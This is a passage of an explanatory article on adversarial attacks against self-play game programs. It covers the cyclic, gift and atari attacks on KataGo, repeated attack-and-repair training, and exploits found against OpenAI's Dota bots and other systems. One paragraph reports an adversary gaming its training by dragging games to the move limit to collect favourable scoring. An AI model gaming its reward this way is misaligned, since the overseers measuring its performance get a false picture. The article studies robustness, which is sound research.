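Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten an unrepaired KataGo in 14 of 15 games, found the December 2023 network harder to beat. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, he failed more than 20 times with the newer ring shape before winning a game at 512 visits. In the failed attempts, KataGo detected the danger in time.

In the game he won, Pelrine threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring while filling one of the ring's liberties. KataGo could not safely connect the tail, so it played elsewhere and Pelrine captured the tail. KataGo would still have been well ahead if it had saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere again. Pelrine had found that his last threat before capturing the ring needed to be valuable in its own right, so that it did not reveal the danger to the ring.

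He found the large rings easier, beating the same network at 4,096 visits after two failed attempts. These few games suggest that the repair made the attack harder for people to carry out, but they show that a strong amateur could learn a new version of it.

### An attack without rings

Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from an early checkpoint that hadn't yet learned to capture rings, hoping it would find a different attack. It learned the *gift attack*, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't capture one in return.

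Suppose a white stone has two liberties left, and White adds a second stone on one of them, so the pair has one liberty left. Black captures both stones by playing there. White would normally recapture Black's new stone by playing where the first white stone stood, but this would recreate the position from before White added the second stone. The ban on repeated positions therefore forces White to play elsewhere. Black can then make a second eye with the next move and save a group that had been dead.

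The adversary arranges the board so that a gift from KataGo will revive one of the adversary's large groups. KataGo's mistake is especially strange because its network receives an input that marks the moves the repetition rule forbids. The gift wouldn't help KataGo even without that rule.

In one game, KataGo's December 2023 network, playing at 512 visits, estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. At move 344 it made the same kind of offer where a large group was at stake, and the adversary saved the group three moves later. Another offer at move 366 decided the game, which the adversary won by 10.5 points.

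The adversary won 91 per cent of its games at these settings, and training it took about 6 per cent of the computing used to train the network. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network is already superhuman at 64 visits, so KataGo was playing strongly by ordinary standards. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches heavily. Pelrine succeeded only when KataGo was limited to one visit, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones.

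The training also had a loophole. The program scored unfinished games as they stood after a fixed number of moves, and the adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached this limit. At one point 59 per cent of its games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues started counting such games as losses, which reduced the share to 22 per cent, and then increased the penalty until the share fell to zero.

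The gift attack shows that even completely fixing KataGo's weakness to rings would not have made it robust. The repairs probably didn't create this flaw, because Wu found that older networks also misjudge the positions the attack leads to. After he added examples to the training data, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

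KataGo's own training used few attack positions because its developers also wanted to preserve its normal strength. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive defence called *iterated adversarial training*. They started with Latest, the unrepaired network that Wang and colleagues had attacked, and repeated two steps:

1. Train the victim against a frozen copy of the current adversary until its results stop improving.
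2. Freeze the repaired victim and train the adversary until it wins again, or until the computing set aside for that round runs out.

In the first step, the victim played 18 per cent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves, so a game against the adversary produced half as much data as a self-play game, and about 10 per cent of the new training data came from those games. In earlier tests, the victim played worse in general when this share was much larger, and overcame the weakness more slowly when it was much smaller.

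Each repair worked against the adversary it was meant to stop. At 256 visits, the victim soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against that adversary, though rarely all of them, and it usually kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. It remained easy to beat when it used very little search.

The adversaries kept attacking rings but changed the details. One built a very large group inside the ring, and others used small groups or groups involved in kos. The last one usually used a diamond of four stones. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against all of them, usually by capturing the inner group before losing the ring, but the network's defense against one variation only partly carried over to the others.

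After the ninth repair, Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary once more. It won 59 per cent of games when the repaired network used 4,096 visits, and 42 per cent when it used 65,536. In total, the adversary had used 26 per cent as much computing as the repaired network, whose total includes the computing used by all the adversaries it trained against.

#### New adversaries against the final network

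Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds. One of them, the *atari* adversary, leads KataGo to build a ring that contains *bamboo joints*. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones that face each other across two empty points. It is usually a strong shape, because if the opponent plays on one of these points, the owner can play on the other and connect the pairs.

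The adversary fills the ring's other liberties and then threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects, which uses up a liberty it can't spare, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have captured any of several enemy stones instead of connecting. In Go, a group that can be captured on the next move is "in atari", and the adversary is named for leaving many such stones on the board.

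The atari adversary took about 5 per cent as much compute to train as the repaired network. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

The second adversary often passes on its first few turns, and *Iterated adversarial training*, the website's page on these attacks, only speculates about why this helps. The adversary won about 91 per cent of games at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. When playing Black, it also depends on a KataGo setting that stops White from passing in reply to the first pass and winning immediately on komi. Tseng and colleagues think that without this setting, training would probably have found a different cyclic attack.

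#### The price in ordinary strength

The repaired network was also weaker in normal play. When both programs used 4,096 visits, it lost 66 per cent of its games to Latest, the network it had started from. That is a difference of about 115 Elo points.

It isn't clear how much of this loss came from the adversary games. To simplify the experiment, Tseng and colleagues had also switched off several features of KataGo's usual training, including handicap games and varied komi. KataGo's main training run used far fewer attack positions and continued to produce stronger networks.

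### How much did the repairs achieve?

The adversaries in the table all used 600 visits per move. The table gives training compute as a share of the compute used to train the network under attack, and it includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the attack started from.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
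| Latest (2022, unrepaired) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Latest (2022, unrepaired) | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Large rings | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Large rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
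| After nine repairs | Last of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine repairs | Last of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine repairs | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine repairs | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |

For the original attack, the table uses Tseng and colleagues' estimate of 10 per cent. Wang and colleagues had earlier given a figure of about 14 per cent, using a lower estimate of the compute used to train KataGo.

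None of the repaired networks meets the human standard. An amateur could avoid the losing moves in all these attacks by capturing the group inside the ring in time, keeping the two stones, or not filling the ring's last liberty.

The defence looks better when measured by the computing needed to train an attacker. The original adversary took 2,223 days on one V100 GPU to reach a win rate of 97 per cent at 4,096 visits. The last adversary in the nine-round series had used 7,337 days in total and won only 59 per cent at the same setting. The attacks also became narrower and harder for a person to copy. But someone who already has a working adversary can update it with far less computing, as with the large-ring attack, which took 293 days.

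Extra search helps more against some attacks than others. The atari adversary almost stops winning when KataGo searches eight times as much, but the large-ring adversary still wins more than half its games when KataGo searches sixteen times as much. Every repaired network gained less from extra search against the strongest adversaries than against a fixed copy of itself.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a network is safe. After nine repairs, the network lost only 4 per cent of games to the atari adversary at 4,096 visits, but it lost 59 per cent to the last adversary of the series with the same amount of search. An adversary's progress in training is also hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary improved little for several hundred days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search.

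#### Finding attacks costs more than repairing them

Across the nine rounds, the repairs took 282 days on one V100 GPU, and training the adversaries took 5,114 days, about 18 times as long. In the fourth round, the repair took 8 days and the next attack took 1,195.

The work of finding attacks falls on the defender as well as the attacker, because the defender has to find attacks before training against them. An attacker needs only one that works. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a full defence might be possible if researchers could easily produce many varied attacks.

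One idea is *latent adversarial training*, in which researchers alter the numbers inside a network until it behaves badly, then train it to behave well despite the change. They don't need to find a sequence of moves that would cause the same bad behavior. Tseng and colleagues suggested this method but did not test it on Go.

Wu is less optimistic about adding examples. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying research problem unsolved. A race to capture can involve different numbers of liberties, eyes of different sizes, kos, and three or four groups at once. Each variation multiplies the number of cases, so the network can still misevaluate a large enough ring with the right combination of these features.

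People can often understand the principle from a few examples, but networks seem to need examples of most of the combinations. The nine-round experiment supports Wu's view because the network learned to handle one version of the ring after another without learning a rule that covered them all.

### Training against a population

A more thorough approach would make the search for weaknesses a permanent part of training. DeepMind did this in AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar trained in a *league* of current and past players. The main players faced the whole league but played more games against opponents that often beat them. Other players, called *exploiters*, trained to find weaknesses in the main players or in the league as a whole.

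An exploiter is trained to beat the main player, much as the adversaries were trained to beat KataGo, but the main player also trains against it. The exploiter can use a strategy that would do poorly against most opponents and that ordinary self-play would quickly abandon.

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) is a more formal version of the same idea. The method keeps a population of strategies and plays them against each other to fill a table of average results. It then calculates an equilibrium mix for that table, trains a best response to the mix, and adds the new strategy to the population. In rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock alone, it works as follows:

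| Population | Equilibrium mix | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper, which is added |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors, which is added |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | No strategy gains anything |

Instead of cycling, PSRO stops after two additions, because the mix takes all the earlier strategies into account.

In Go, finding a best response is the step that takes the most compute. The method has no guarantee if training fails to find one, and the adversary in the nine-round experiment sometimes got stuck. That experiment resembled a small population, since the victim's training data included games from all earlier rounds. A larger population with more varied starting points might do better, but each new attacker would require more compute.

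#### Aiming for an equilibrium directly

DeepNash, which DeepMind presented in 2022, learned Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. It uses neither search nor a population. Its training changes the reward to discourage sudden moves away from a reference policy:

changed reward = game reward − η log(π(*a*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*a*)) + the opponent's matching penalty

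Here π(*a*) is the player's current probability of choosing action *a*, π<sub>ref</sub>(*a*) is its probability under the reference policy, and η sets the size of the penalty. If η is 0.2 and the player has raised an action's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the penalty for choosing that action is 0.2 × log 2, or about 0.14. The penalty stops the two sides from endlessly cycling through responses to each other's latest strategy, so training settles on a stable policy. That policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. When the calculations are exact, the successive policies approach a Nash equilibrium.

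Tseng and colleagues name PSRO and DeepNash as methods that might find strategies like the cyclic attack and train a system to resist them. PSRO seems more promising because it looks for opponents that beat the current mix of strategies. DeepNash still learns from games against itself, and nothing in its reward specifically makes large rings more common. Its guarantee also depends on accurate values for positions it rarely reaches, which is where KataGo fails.

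Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, studies self-play alongside fictitious self-play, equilibrium methods and *double oracle*, the older method that PSRO extends. The experiments include two-player video games and games small enough to store in a table. Results from such games can't establish whether any of these methods would remove a rare flaw from a program that plays full-sized Go.

#### Changing the program while people attack it

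Wang and colleagues' adversary practised against a version of KataGo that never changed. A defender could remove this advantage by updating the program as attacks appear. Tseng and colleagues also mention *stateful* defences, which record past queries or games and can use them to recognise an attack in progress.

Such a defence would suit a program that people can reach only through a server. It would work less well for KataGo, because an attacker can download a copy and practise in private. A server that learned from its losses could still stop one person winning repeatedly with the same trick. KataGo's normal development already does something similar over months. For example, Wu added positions from new attacks in February 2024.

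### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network is the newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked. That month, the KataGo project also began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, called b28c512. Tseng and colleagues did not test these because their modified version of KataGo couldn't run them without extra engineering work.

Most later KataGo releases dealt with other matters. Version 1.16.0, in April 2025, changed how the program generates training data and added support for Apple's graphics system. Version 1.16.4, in October 2025, introduced an experimental evaluation cache and fixed bugs.

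In May 2026, version 1.16.5 of KataGo added experimental code for training transformers, though the playing engine couldn't run them yet. It also added Muon, a method for adjusting a network's settings that trains it much faster than KataGo's earlier methods. The release notes list no new defence against adversaries, but such work may have continued, because KataGo's developers can change the training positions without releasing new software.

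KataGo had released transformer networks for general use by early August 2026, and KataGo versions 1.18.0 and 1.18.1 were out by late August. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei reports that it switched to the strongest of these networks and kept the same number of search steps. It says the analysis is significantly stronger at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. However, AI Sensei is advertising its own upgrade, and it doesn't mention rings or gifts.

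Nobody appears to have published an attack on KataGo's new transformer networks. The cyclic attack worked on Tseng and colleagues' own transformer, so switching to a transformer doesn't necessarily remove the flaw. But that program had trained far less than KataGo, so its losses don't show how KataGo's transformers would do. A useful test would be to train a new adversary against them, because the May 2024 network beat the older adversaries but later lost to the large-ring attack.

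## Have systems in other games failed in the same way?

Other programs that learned by self-play also have blind spots, but no known case matches the cyclic attack on KataGo, in which an adversary of novice strength regularly beats a superhuman program. Some of the other programs were much weaker than KataGo, and nobody has attacked OpenAI Five as thoroughly as KataGo.

The evidence comes from people who looked for flaws, from adversaries trained against one fixed system, and from games with a known solution. People find only the flaws they can think of in the time they have. A trained adversary can play far more games, but its training may get stuck before it finds the worst flaw. With a known solution, researchers can identify every wrong move, including those that a real opponent would never punish.

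### How people beat OpenAI's one-against-one bot

Before OpenAI Five, OpenAI built a bot for one-on-one Dota 2, where a player wins by killing the opponent's hero twice or destroying a tower. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the bot learned by self-play, without tree search or examples of human play. In August 2017, it beat the top professional Arteezy ten games to none. It then beat Sumail, the best player in this format, six games to none, and he called it unbeatable.

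By then, another professional, Pajkatt, had already won a game against it. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how he bought a magic wand, an item that can restore health, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight and healed himself with the wand. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but OpenAI chose which items the bot could buy in training, and an early wand was not among them. OpenAI added the purchase to the training games.

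Two days later, the bot had learned to let itself lose health at the start of a game, which tempted its opponent, a copy of itself, to attack too aggressively. More self-play taught the bot to counter this trick, because the copies were already using it against each other. But self-play couldn't prepare the bot for an item that never appeared in its games.

OpenAI then let visitors at a tournament play more than 1,000 games against the bot and try anything they liked. Three methods worked:

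- **Creep pulling.** Each side's creeps, small computer-controlled soldiers, march towards the enemy in waves. A player could get the bot's creeps to chase him as soon as they appeared. Eventually dozens followed him around the map, and the bot's tower slowly fell without their support.
- **Extra speed.** Two cheap items made the player much faster than the bot at the start, which allowed an early kill. The player then needed only one more.
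- **Early spells.** A very skilled player could kill the bot at the start by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

Creep pulling is the most similar to the attack on KataGo, because it's an odd plan that the bot's own copies probably never tried and it doesn't require winning a fight. OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of games people won, so we can't tell how reliable any of these methods was. OpenAI expected to fix each one as it had fixed the wand problem. For the team game, OpenAI wanted a system that could cope with strange situations it had never seen.

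### OpenAI Five's public games

In April 2019, OpenAI wrote that it had known the one-against-one bot would be exploitable, but didn't know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. It opened the Arena to the public from 18 to 21 April, a few days after the match with OG. OpenAI Five played 3,193 teams there, and 29 of them (0.9 per cent) beat it at least once.

Many people left games that were going badly, some right after the teams chose their heroes. Berner and colleagues counted all 3,140 abandoned games as wins for OpenAI Five, although a few probably ended for technical or personal reasons.

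| | Games | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 7,257 | 7,215 | 42 | 99.4% |
| Without abandoned games | 4,117 | 4,075 | 42 | 99.0% |

Leaving out the abandoned games barely changes the win rate. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games and more than six hours. According to ONE Esports, the winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who won in 45 minutes.

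Most of the winners were very good players. GamesBeat gives their average matchmaking rating as 6,500, and OpenAI estimated that a rating of 5,000 puts a player in about the top 5 per cent. In Go, a player far below professional level could beat KataGo by following a set of steps. The Arena record contains no evidence that ordinary players could do the same against OpenAI Five.

#### The team that won ten times

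One team did find a plan that it could repeat, and won ten games in a row. That streak is unlikely to be luck, because a team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. The other 28 successful teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once.

According to ONE Esports, the team avoided large fights and attacked along separate paths. It also killed OpenAI Five's creeps before they could reach the team's base. In Dota 2, buildings take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five had trouble breaking through. The team's heroes used invisibility to escape ambushes, attack buildings and slip away. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and destroyed the Ancient quickly because OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

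WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that the version of OpenAI Five in the Arena did not learn from its games. A successful plan therefore kept working, and KataGo's opponents had the same advantage.

OpenAI Five had struggled with invisibility before. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reports that in an earlier exhibition match, human players used invisibility to escape with little resistance. The program also placed its wards, which reveal parts of the map, where they were of little use. OpenAI knew about both problems, but further training evidently did not remove them.

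Some of OpenAI Five's weaknesses did not come from self-play. After the Arena, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that the scripted parts of the system were a clear weakness that more training would not change. He thought the program could still learn to handle invisibility, though. In a Reddit Q&A during the Arena, OpenAI team member nadipity said that a script decided when to buy wards. Another participant noted that the program didn't receive the position of some area spells, so its heroes walked into them and left only after taking damage. A member of OpenAI's team agreed that such inputs were missing.

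#### How much the Arena shows

Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found easy exploits like those that work against hand-written game bots, and that this made OpenAI more confident that it could make future systems robust. The first claim fits the record, since only one team found a plan that worked many times, and that plan required good coordination.

The second claim is harder to support. Years of ordinary play against Go programs had not revealed the cyclic attack, and the adversary that found it played about a million training games. People played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five in the Arena. They learn much more from each game than a neural network does, but they could easily have missed a similar flaw in four days.

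### Adversaries trained against one system

#### Simulated robots

Some of the researchers who attacked KataGo had earlier used the same method, victim-play, on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis and colleagues trained adversaries against robots that had learned by self-play. Each pair of robots competed in a simple physical contest, such as wrestling or a penalty kick.

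Several of the adversaries won without doing the task properly. A goalkeeper, for example, dropped to the ground in an odd posture instead of guarding the goal, and the kicker often failed to score. The victim's network received the adversary's posture as part of its input, and an unfamiliar posture was enough to disrupt the victim's own movements. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the victim, the victim did much better against the adversary but worse against normal opponents.

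As in Go, the adversary wins with behaviour that would be useless against a competent player. But the robots were not superhuman at anything, and they used no search. A robot also has to keep its balance constantly, so a bad reaction to a strange input can make it fall over and lose immediately, whereas KataGo has time to examine the position before every move and still loses its rings.

#### A replica of AlphaZero

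The attack by Timbers and colleagues on a private replica of AlphaZero is much more like the attack on KataGo. They trained an adversary to approximate a best response to the replica, using a search similar to adversarial MCTS. It won 90 per cent of its games when the replica played without search and 65 per cent when the replica used 800 visits.

If the two sides played each colour equally often, the replica's exploitability was at least the adversary's win rate minus one half, which is 0.40 of a game without search and 0.15 at 800 visits. The cyclic adversary won more often against KataGo, but this doesn't show that the replica was more robust, because the KataGo attackers used a different training procedure and possibly much more compute.

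#### Liar's Poker

In Liar's Poker, more training made the program harder to exploit. Each player holds a hidden hand of digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s". The next player must bid higher or challenge. If everyone else challenges, the bidder can change the bid once or have the digits counted. A bidder who is correct wins one unit from every other player, and one who is wrong loses one unit to each of them.

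Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used DeepNash's training method to train a program called Solly on a small version of the game, with three digits per hand and only the digits 1 to 3. In 100 three-player hands against two elite human players, Solly won an average of 0.17 units per hand. The standard error was 0.15, so the result is compatible with equal skill.

The researchers then saved versions of Solly at different stages of training and trained new adversaries against each. In the three-player game, one adversary played against two fixed copies of Solly. The adversaries won about 1.0 unit per round against a version with very little training, but only about 0.25 against the most advanced versions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round.

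Dewey and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds. They also tried an adversary with a network four times as wide, and it did no better, so a weak network is a less likely explanation for the low scores. But Solly's adversaries each trained for only a million steps, and longer training might have found a better strategy, as it did for the cyclic adversary.

Even the fully trained Solly had weaknesses that people did not exploit. In the two-player game, elite humans won 52 of 100 hands against it, but 100 hands are too few for a clear result. A trained adversary won 56 per cent of 1,000 hands and gained about 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3, so the gain is small but very unlikely to be chance.

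Two differences from Go may explain why training helped so much here. The game is small, so most types of situation probably come up often in training, and Solly's training method is designed to reduce exploitability. Dewey and colleagues did not compare that method with ordinary self-play, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed.

### Nim, a game with a simple solution

In games with a known solution, researchers can check every move for mistakes without needing an opponent who exploits them. Nim is the simplest example. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is *impartial*, meaning that both players have the same moves available in every position.

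A rule published in 1901 identifies the winner. Write the size of each pile in binary, as a sum of fours, twos and ones, and count the 1s in each column. The *nim-sum* has a 1 for every column with an odd count and a 0 for every column with an even count. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, it works as follows:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
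| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the nim-sum is all zeros, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every column even. Here only the twos column is odd, and the winning move is to take two counters from the pile of 3. This leaves 1, 4 and 5, with an even count in every column. The opponent must change exactly one pile, which makes at least one column odd. The first player can always make the columns even again, and this continues until the first player takes the last counter.

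#### Why the rule is hard to learn

The rule depends on *parity*, or whether a count is odd or even. Neural networks usually learn from features that make a result somewhat more likely. Seeing most of a Go board is enough for a good guess about who is ahead, but seeing all but one of the piles in Nim is almost useless for that purpose.

Suppose the pile of 3 in the example were hidden. The player to move would lose only if that pile held exactly one counter. Changing the visible piles would change the losing number, but there would still be only one. The visible piles therefore give almost no information about who is winning, and a network gets little benefit from a partly correct rule.

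Self-play makes this harder because the first games are nearly random, so the system often loses from winning positions, which are then wrongly labeled as losing. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) cite their earlier finding that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing on parity problems of moderate length. A network that guesses can't guide the search, so the next games are little better than the previous ones.

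#### Beating opponents and playing every position correctly

Zhou and Riis call a program a *champion* if it gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, and an *expert* if it plays correctly in every position that can arise. A champion doesn't have to be an expert if it can steer the game towards positions it plays correctly.

Their example is a game with one pile of two counters and 100 piles of one. The first player wins by taking the whole pile of two. Each turn then removes one single counter, so neither player has a real choice, and the opponent runs out of moves first. A program can therefore become a champion by memorising one move. But if the pile of two remains after some single counters are taken, the right move depends on whether an odd or even number of single counters is left, and the program may never have learned this.

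Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on three sizes of Nim and compared their networks with the nim-sum rule.

| Starting piles | Possible positions | Search steps per move | Value network correct about the winner | Policy network's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | Much better than random |
| The same and 11 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% | Smaller advantage over random |
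| The same, 11 and 13 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% | About random |

With seven piles, the value network did no better than chance at judging the game. The program's rating against its own earlier versions still rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off.

More search didn't always help. With piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the pile of 9, but the policy network assigned a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight. The program had tried the winning move only once after 65,536 search steps, and about nine times after more than four million. In another position, with six piles, the search found the winning move after 65,536 steps because the policy network had assigned less probability to the wrong moves. KataGo's search can likewise neglect a move that would save its position when its policy network assigns too much probability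 to other moves.

#### Is parity really the cause?

To test whether the networks were the problem, Zhou and Riis replaced them with tables with a separate entry for every position. With five piles, the table's move choices were about 80 per cent accurate, about twice as accurate as the policy network's, but its estimates of the winner were only about as good as the value network's. This suggests that the network's weakness at this size was mainly in choosing moves.

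In a second test, each player could take counters only from their own piles. The best strategy in this version is always to take one counter at a time, to avoid running out of moves. The program learned this within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis see this as further evidence that parity was the obstacle. But this version is so much easier that almost any method should learn it quickly, so the test is weaker evidence than the comparison with tables.

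The experiments also ran their searches on only eight processors, a tiny fraction of AlphaZero's hardware. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not try every network design, and that theirs treats the order of the piles as meaningful when it isn't. Their results show that AlphaZero's method can fail badly on a simple game, but leave open whether it could succeed with more hardware or a different network.

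#### A strong chess program

Zhou and Riis also tested Leela Chess Zero on a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy network gave a losing move a probability of 50.4 per cent and the winning move 20.7 per cent, but the search corrected the mistake within a few steps.

Leela failed more seriously on a position from one of its games against Stockfish. White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela didn't find it after searching more than a million positions. A conventional alpha-beta search would find it almost instantly. Leela's policy network had given the correct first move a probability of 16.5 per cent, so the search almost certainly tried that move and must have neglected moves later in the line.

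These positions show that a superhuman chess program can miss a win that another program finds easily, but not that an opponent could regularly lead Leela into such positions.

### Chomp and Connect Four

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tested AlphaZero's method on Chomp, another impartial game, and on Connect Four. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square from a rectangular grid and removing it together with all squares below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned square in the top left corner loses.

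The first player can always win Chomp on a board of more than one square. If taking only the bottom right square wins, the first player does that. If it doesn't, the opponent must have a winning reply, and the first player could have opened with that move, because it also removes the bottom right square. This proves that a winning move exists without identifying it.

Connect Four, by contrast, isn't impartial, because each player has discs of their own colour. Players drop them into a vertical grid and try to line up four. Computers can calculate the correct result of any position in either game at the board sizes Kong and colleagues used.

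Kong and colleagues had their programs play 60 full games against themselves in each setting and compared the moves with those of an exact solver. They also trained a second version, whose policy network was also trained to predict the solver's best moves.

| Game | Standard training: games without a mistake | Standard training: correct moves | With the solver's moves: games without a mistake | With the solver's moves: correct moves |
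|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 0 of 60 | 61% | 34 of 60 | 95% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 0 of 60 | 47% | 60 of 60 | 100% |
| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 79% | 0 of 60 | 85% |

The Connect Four figures may exaggerate the number of serious mistakes. The solver gives faster wins a higher score, so a move that wins more slowly may count as wrong. But in an example game, the solver's score repeatedly switched between a win, a draw and a loss, so some of the mistakes did change the result.

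On square Chomp boards, the standard program found the right move whenever it had a winning position in the games that Kong and colleagues traced. This is probably because square boards have a simple winning plan. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other line. No such simple plan is known for larger non-square boards.

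The improvement with the solver's moves complicates Zhou and Riis's explanation. The network could learn to play all 60 games on the 10 × 11 board perfectly when it was trained on correct moves, so the standard program's failure there came at least partly from training on the moves its own search produced. Kong and colleagues also tried adding several earlier positions to the network's input, as an earlier study had suggested, but this didn't help.

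Even the program that played 60 perfect games chose a correct move in only 29 of 35 cases when Kong and colleagues started it from random positions on the same board. In Zhou and Riis's terms, it was not an expert, though it may have come close to being a champion without learning to play the whole game.

### Where the comparison with Go breaks down

Several of these systems failed in situations that were rare or absent in their training, such as an early magic wand or a goalkeeper lying on the ground. KataGo's trouble with large rings has a similar cause. In Nim with five piles, however, the program could visit most of the 3,840 positions many times, and its policy network still chose many wrong moves. Rarity therefore can't explain every such failure, and it also doesn't explain why Go networks misjudge ladders.

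The cases also differ in how good the winner was at the game. The cyclic adversary loses to amateurs, so its wins against KataGo must come from a particular flaw in KataGo. Someone who uses the nim-sum rule plays Nim perfectly, and would beat the seven-pile program by being the better player. The teams that beat OpenAI Five were very strong players, and at least one of them also exploited a repeatable weakness.

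A closer comparison would require training an adversary against another superhuman system and then checking whether weak players can beat that adversary. This is no longer possible with OpenAI Five, because OpenAI closed public access after the Arena and retired the program from competition. Leela Chess Zero would be a better candidate, since anyone can download it and play it as often as they like.
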